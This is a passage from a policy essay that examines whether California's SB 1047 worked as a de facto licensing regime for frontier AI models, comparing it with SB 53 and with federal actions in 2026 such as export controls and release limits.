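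The April draft supports Wiener on licensing, since a developer filed its papers and did not have to wait for an answer. But he overstated his case when he also wrote that the bill "doesn't ban training or deployment of any models". A developer without the exemption could not train a model, or later release it, if an unreasonable risk remained. Wiener also conceded that the Attorney General could "prevent a company from developing or releasing a model" by proving an imminent threat to public safety, which he called "a very high bar". He did not mention that a judge would have had to make the order.

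At a town hall shortly before the June amendments, Wiener said he had turned down a slightly different proposal, which would have required a licence to train models above a certain size. He did not want the government "deciding what models can and can't be training", according to Transformer's *SB 1047 is 'not looking to cover startups'*.

In July the journalist Kelsey Piper interviewed Wiener for Vox and asked who would decide whether a risk was unreasonable. He replied that the bill did not require a licence and that companies did not need an agency's permission to release a model. This was true but did not answer the question. The developer would have decided first, and a court might have decided later.

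Wiener addressed licensing again on 11 August 2024 in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, written to Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat in the US House of Representatives who had criticised the bill. He called "licensing or pre-clearance from a government entity" overly invasive and attributed that approach to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI.

### The auditor's certificate

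The denials from June and early July need a larger qualification. In their analysis of 18 June, the Assembly privacy committee's staff denied a "state-sponsored licensing regime" but also set out the committee's proposed amendments. One of these came closer to a licence than anything else in the drafts. It would have required developers, from 1 January 2028, to get a certificate of compliance from an outside auditor before using or releasing a covered model. The Frontier Model Division would have accredited the auditors for three years at a time.

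Under that rule, a developer would have needed an auditor's approval, and the auditor could have refused. Releasing a model without the certificate would have been unlawful, so a slow auditor could have delayed a launch. The rule fell short of a licence because the auditor would have been a private firm, and the developer could have gone to a different one. The staff's denial is correct in the narrow sense that no official would have granted the certificate. Whether the scheme was "state-sponsored" is more debatable, since the state would have decided who could issue certificates.

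Wiener's next denial came on 1 July, in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024). He wrote that developers did not have to get "permission or a license from the government" before training or releasing a model. This was literally true because of the words "from the government". He mentioned several of the committee's other amendments, including a new power to change the computing threshold, but not the certificate, which was the amendment most relevant to a developer worried about approval.

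The draft of 3 July struck out the certificate as a condition of release, so Wiener's August letter to Lofgren needs no such caveat.

His July letter was less accurate about enforcement. He wrote that the Attorney General could sue only if a developer neglected its safety duties "and if a catastrophe then occurs". The committee staff's summary gave broader grounds: harm of any size or an imminent risk to public safety.

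### Andreessen Horowitz's reply

Andreessen Horowitz (2024) answered Wiener on 2 August in a 14-page letter from its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy. The letter's seven headings cover the bill's reach over startups, perjury, civil liability, California's economy, vagueness, the shutdown requirement and open-source models. Ramaswamy also argued that the bill was unconstitutional because it burdened commerce between states.

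He did not dispute Wiener's denial that the bill required a licence, although it came near the top of the letter he was answering. The only licences he mentioned, in a footnote, were export licences for supercomputers in the 1990s. This was not an admission, since lawyers leave points out for many reasons. But a hidden licence requirement would have been a powerful objection, and the firm had a strong incentive to raise it.

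Ramaswamy came closest to the subject when he complained that software developers had never before had to certify a product's risks to a government, under penalty of perjury, "even before those products are made commercially available". He appears to have been wrong about the timing, because the committee's text gave developers up to 30 days after release to submit their first certification.

Ramaswamy's better point was that executives would have had to swear to estimates of how much harm a model might do and how likely their safeguards were to fail. He expected their lawyers to tell them to list every conceivable risk, which would make the certifications less informative. That is a good argument against perjury penalties, which the August amendments removed, but it does not imply that anyone had to approve the certifications.

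### How the bill might have worked as a licence

A better argument combines complaints that critics usually made separately, starting with the power to widen the rules. After the Senate vote, Dean Ball warned in Hyperdimensional's *California Senate Passes SB 1047* that the Division could expand its own jurisdiction. The clause he quoted only let the Division issue guidance on thresholds, but the June amendments gave it the power he feared by letting it reset the computing thresholds through regulations from 2027.

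Andreessen Horowitz was wrong to claim that this power had "no requirements or guardrails", because the regulations had to reflect scientific literature and widely accepted standards, and target the models that posed the greatest risk. The Division also could not change the $100 million cost condition. But the firm had identified a gap, because that condition did not apply to fine-tuned versions of covered models. The Division could have lowered the computing threshold for fine-tuning until the bill covered much cheaper projects. The final bill closed this gap with its $10 million minimum.

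The next step in the argument is that a developer could not be sure a court would find its precautions reasonable, and being wrong could be very expensive. Ball pointed out that the Division, besides writing guidance, would have drafted jury instructions on matters such as how a developer's protocol compared with those of its competitors. He thought the instructions were for perjury trials, but they were for lawsuits over the bill's safety duties, and the state's Judicial Council could have declined to adopt them.

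Even with those corrections, the Division would have strongly influenced what counted as reasonable. A cautious company might have sent it a draft protocol and waited for a reply before spending $100 million on training. If every developer had done the same, the Division could have delayed a model by not replying, and the bill would have worked much like a licence requirement.

Finally, a court could have halted a model. Wiener had said in May that the Attorney General would have to prove an imminent threat, but this was no longer true of the bill that passed, which allowed an injunction for a violation that had harmed nobody. Anthropic had proposed a "deterrence model", in which developers would choose their own safety practices and share liability if a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe. Wiener was reluctant to move fully away from enforcement before harm, according to The Nation (2024),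 and he deliberately kept some of it. The threat of an injunction would have given a company another reason to find out what the Attorney General thought before launching a model.

### Why informal consent would have been worth little

The weak point in this argument is that nobody in the state government, including the Division and the Attorney General, had the power to declare a developer's protocol adequate and so protect the developer from a lawsuit. A favourable reply might have helped as evidence of reasonable care, but a court could still have disagreed, so developers would have had less reason to wait for one.

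The argument also depends heavily on the Division, which the August amendments removed. The state's safety guidance would have remained, and a court might have considered it, but developers could have read it without asking anyone for a ruling.

Wiener replied in his May and July letters that developers already faced this kind of uncertainty. California law requires everyone to take reasonable care not to injure others, and anyone harmed can sue. He argued that this existing duty was broader and vaguer than SB 1047. Developers had been releasing models under it without asking officials for permission, which is good evidence that a vague duty need not become a licence.

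Andreessen Horowitz responded that existing liability is narrower than Wiener suggested, because contracts between developers and users often rule out negligence claims for purely financial losses. Such contracts protect a developer from claims by its customers, but do little to protect it from claims by a stranger injured in an attack, who never signed one. The firm's argument that SB 1047 added new remedies was stronger. Penalties based on the cost of training were new and would have made developers more cautious.

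Ball conceded that developers who declined the exemption could "still train their model" after taking precautions, which he thought might last "months or longer". That delay could matter a great deal to a company racing its competitors, but the company could have shortened it by working faster, whereas a licence applicant depends on how fast an official works.

The argument that the bill was a licence in practice is therefore much stronger for the June text, with its active Division and its certificate from 2028, than for the version that reached the governor. For both versions it remains a prediction, because the bill was vetoed before anyone could see how developers and officials would behave under it.

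### Proposals that did require a licence

Wiener had in mind the proposal Altman made in his testimony to a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023. Altman recommended a new agency that would license AI projects above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence. That September the subcommittee's leaders, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, published a one-page framework for AI legislation. They wanted an independent body to license companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models, on conditions including testing before deployment.

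Neither proposal became law, and neither went into much procedural detail. The table compares them with SB 1047 and with what came later.

| Scheme | Must the developer apply? | Can an official refuse? | Is it unlawful to begin before an answer? | What if the official stays silent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's proposal (2023) | Yes | Yes, and could also revoke the licence | Yes | Not specified; a licence implies waiting |
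| Blumenthal–Hawley framework (2023) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not specified; a licence implies waiting |
| SB 1047, June 2024 text, from 2028 | Yes, to a private auditor | No, but the auditor can | Yes, for release | The developer waits for the auditor |
| SB 1047, final text | No | No | No | The developer may proceed |
| SB 53 (2025) | No | No | No | The developer may proceed |
| Federal practice in mid-2026 | Not formally | In effect, yes | Not formally | OpenAI held back its full release |

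### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group on frontier models, and Wiener wrote SB 53 to carry out its recommendations. Newsom signed the bill in autumn 2025, as Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener (2025) note in *Scaling Laws*.

SB 53 relies on disclosure. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million and a model trained using more than 10^26 operations must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. It must also summarise its risk assessments in a report when it releases a model. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) says that the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours to alert the appropriate authorities if lives are in imminent danger.

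SB 53 mostly lacks the features that made SB 1047 look like a possible licence in practice. Officials can recommend changes to the bill's coverage, but only the legislature can make them. Late amendments dropped a requirement for independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The staff's summary lists no ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. A developer therefore has much less reason to seek an official's approval before a launch.

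### Federal practice in 2026

The US government provided a better example of a licence in practice in the summer of 2026. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary framework for the most capable models. The order stated that it did not authorise "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, called this the order's most important clause.

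Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic in a letter telling it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic could not sort users by nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone, according to *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026). The government lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to more safeguards. A senior official blamed the controls on the company's "recklessness" in dealing with vulnerabilities, according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026).

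OpenAI was more cautious with its next model. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and said the government had asked it to limit the release. Altman wrote that OpenAI had planned an open launch. On 8 July the news site Axios reported that the administration had given the company "the green light" for a broad release.

In Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), Adam Conner argued that none of these steps amounted to licensing on its own, but that together they did. The Center is a liberal think tank and a frequent critic of Trump, but Ball, who had worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, reached the same conclusion. In Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he called the arrangement a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" and complained that nobody knew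 what a company had to do to get approval. In October the framework was still unpublished, and Conner wrote in Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that outsiders did not know, among other things, which models it covered.

The word "licence" fits these cases imperfectly. Commerce acted against Anthropic after the models were in use, which resembles revoking a licence more than refusing one. OpenAI, at least formally, agreed to a request, but it held back the full release of a finished model until officials were satisfied, soon after they had forced a competitor to withdraw two models.

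A disclaimer in an official text therefore doesn't settle how a scheme will work, and that applies to Wiener's denials as much as to Trump's order. But the Commerce Department took two models off the market with a letter and could restore them when it was satisfied, whereas California's Attorney General would have needed a judge's order.
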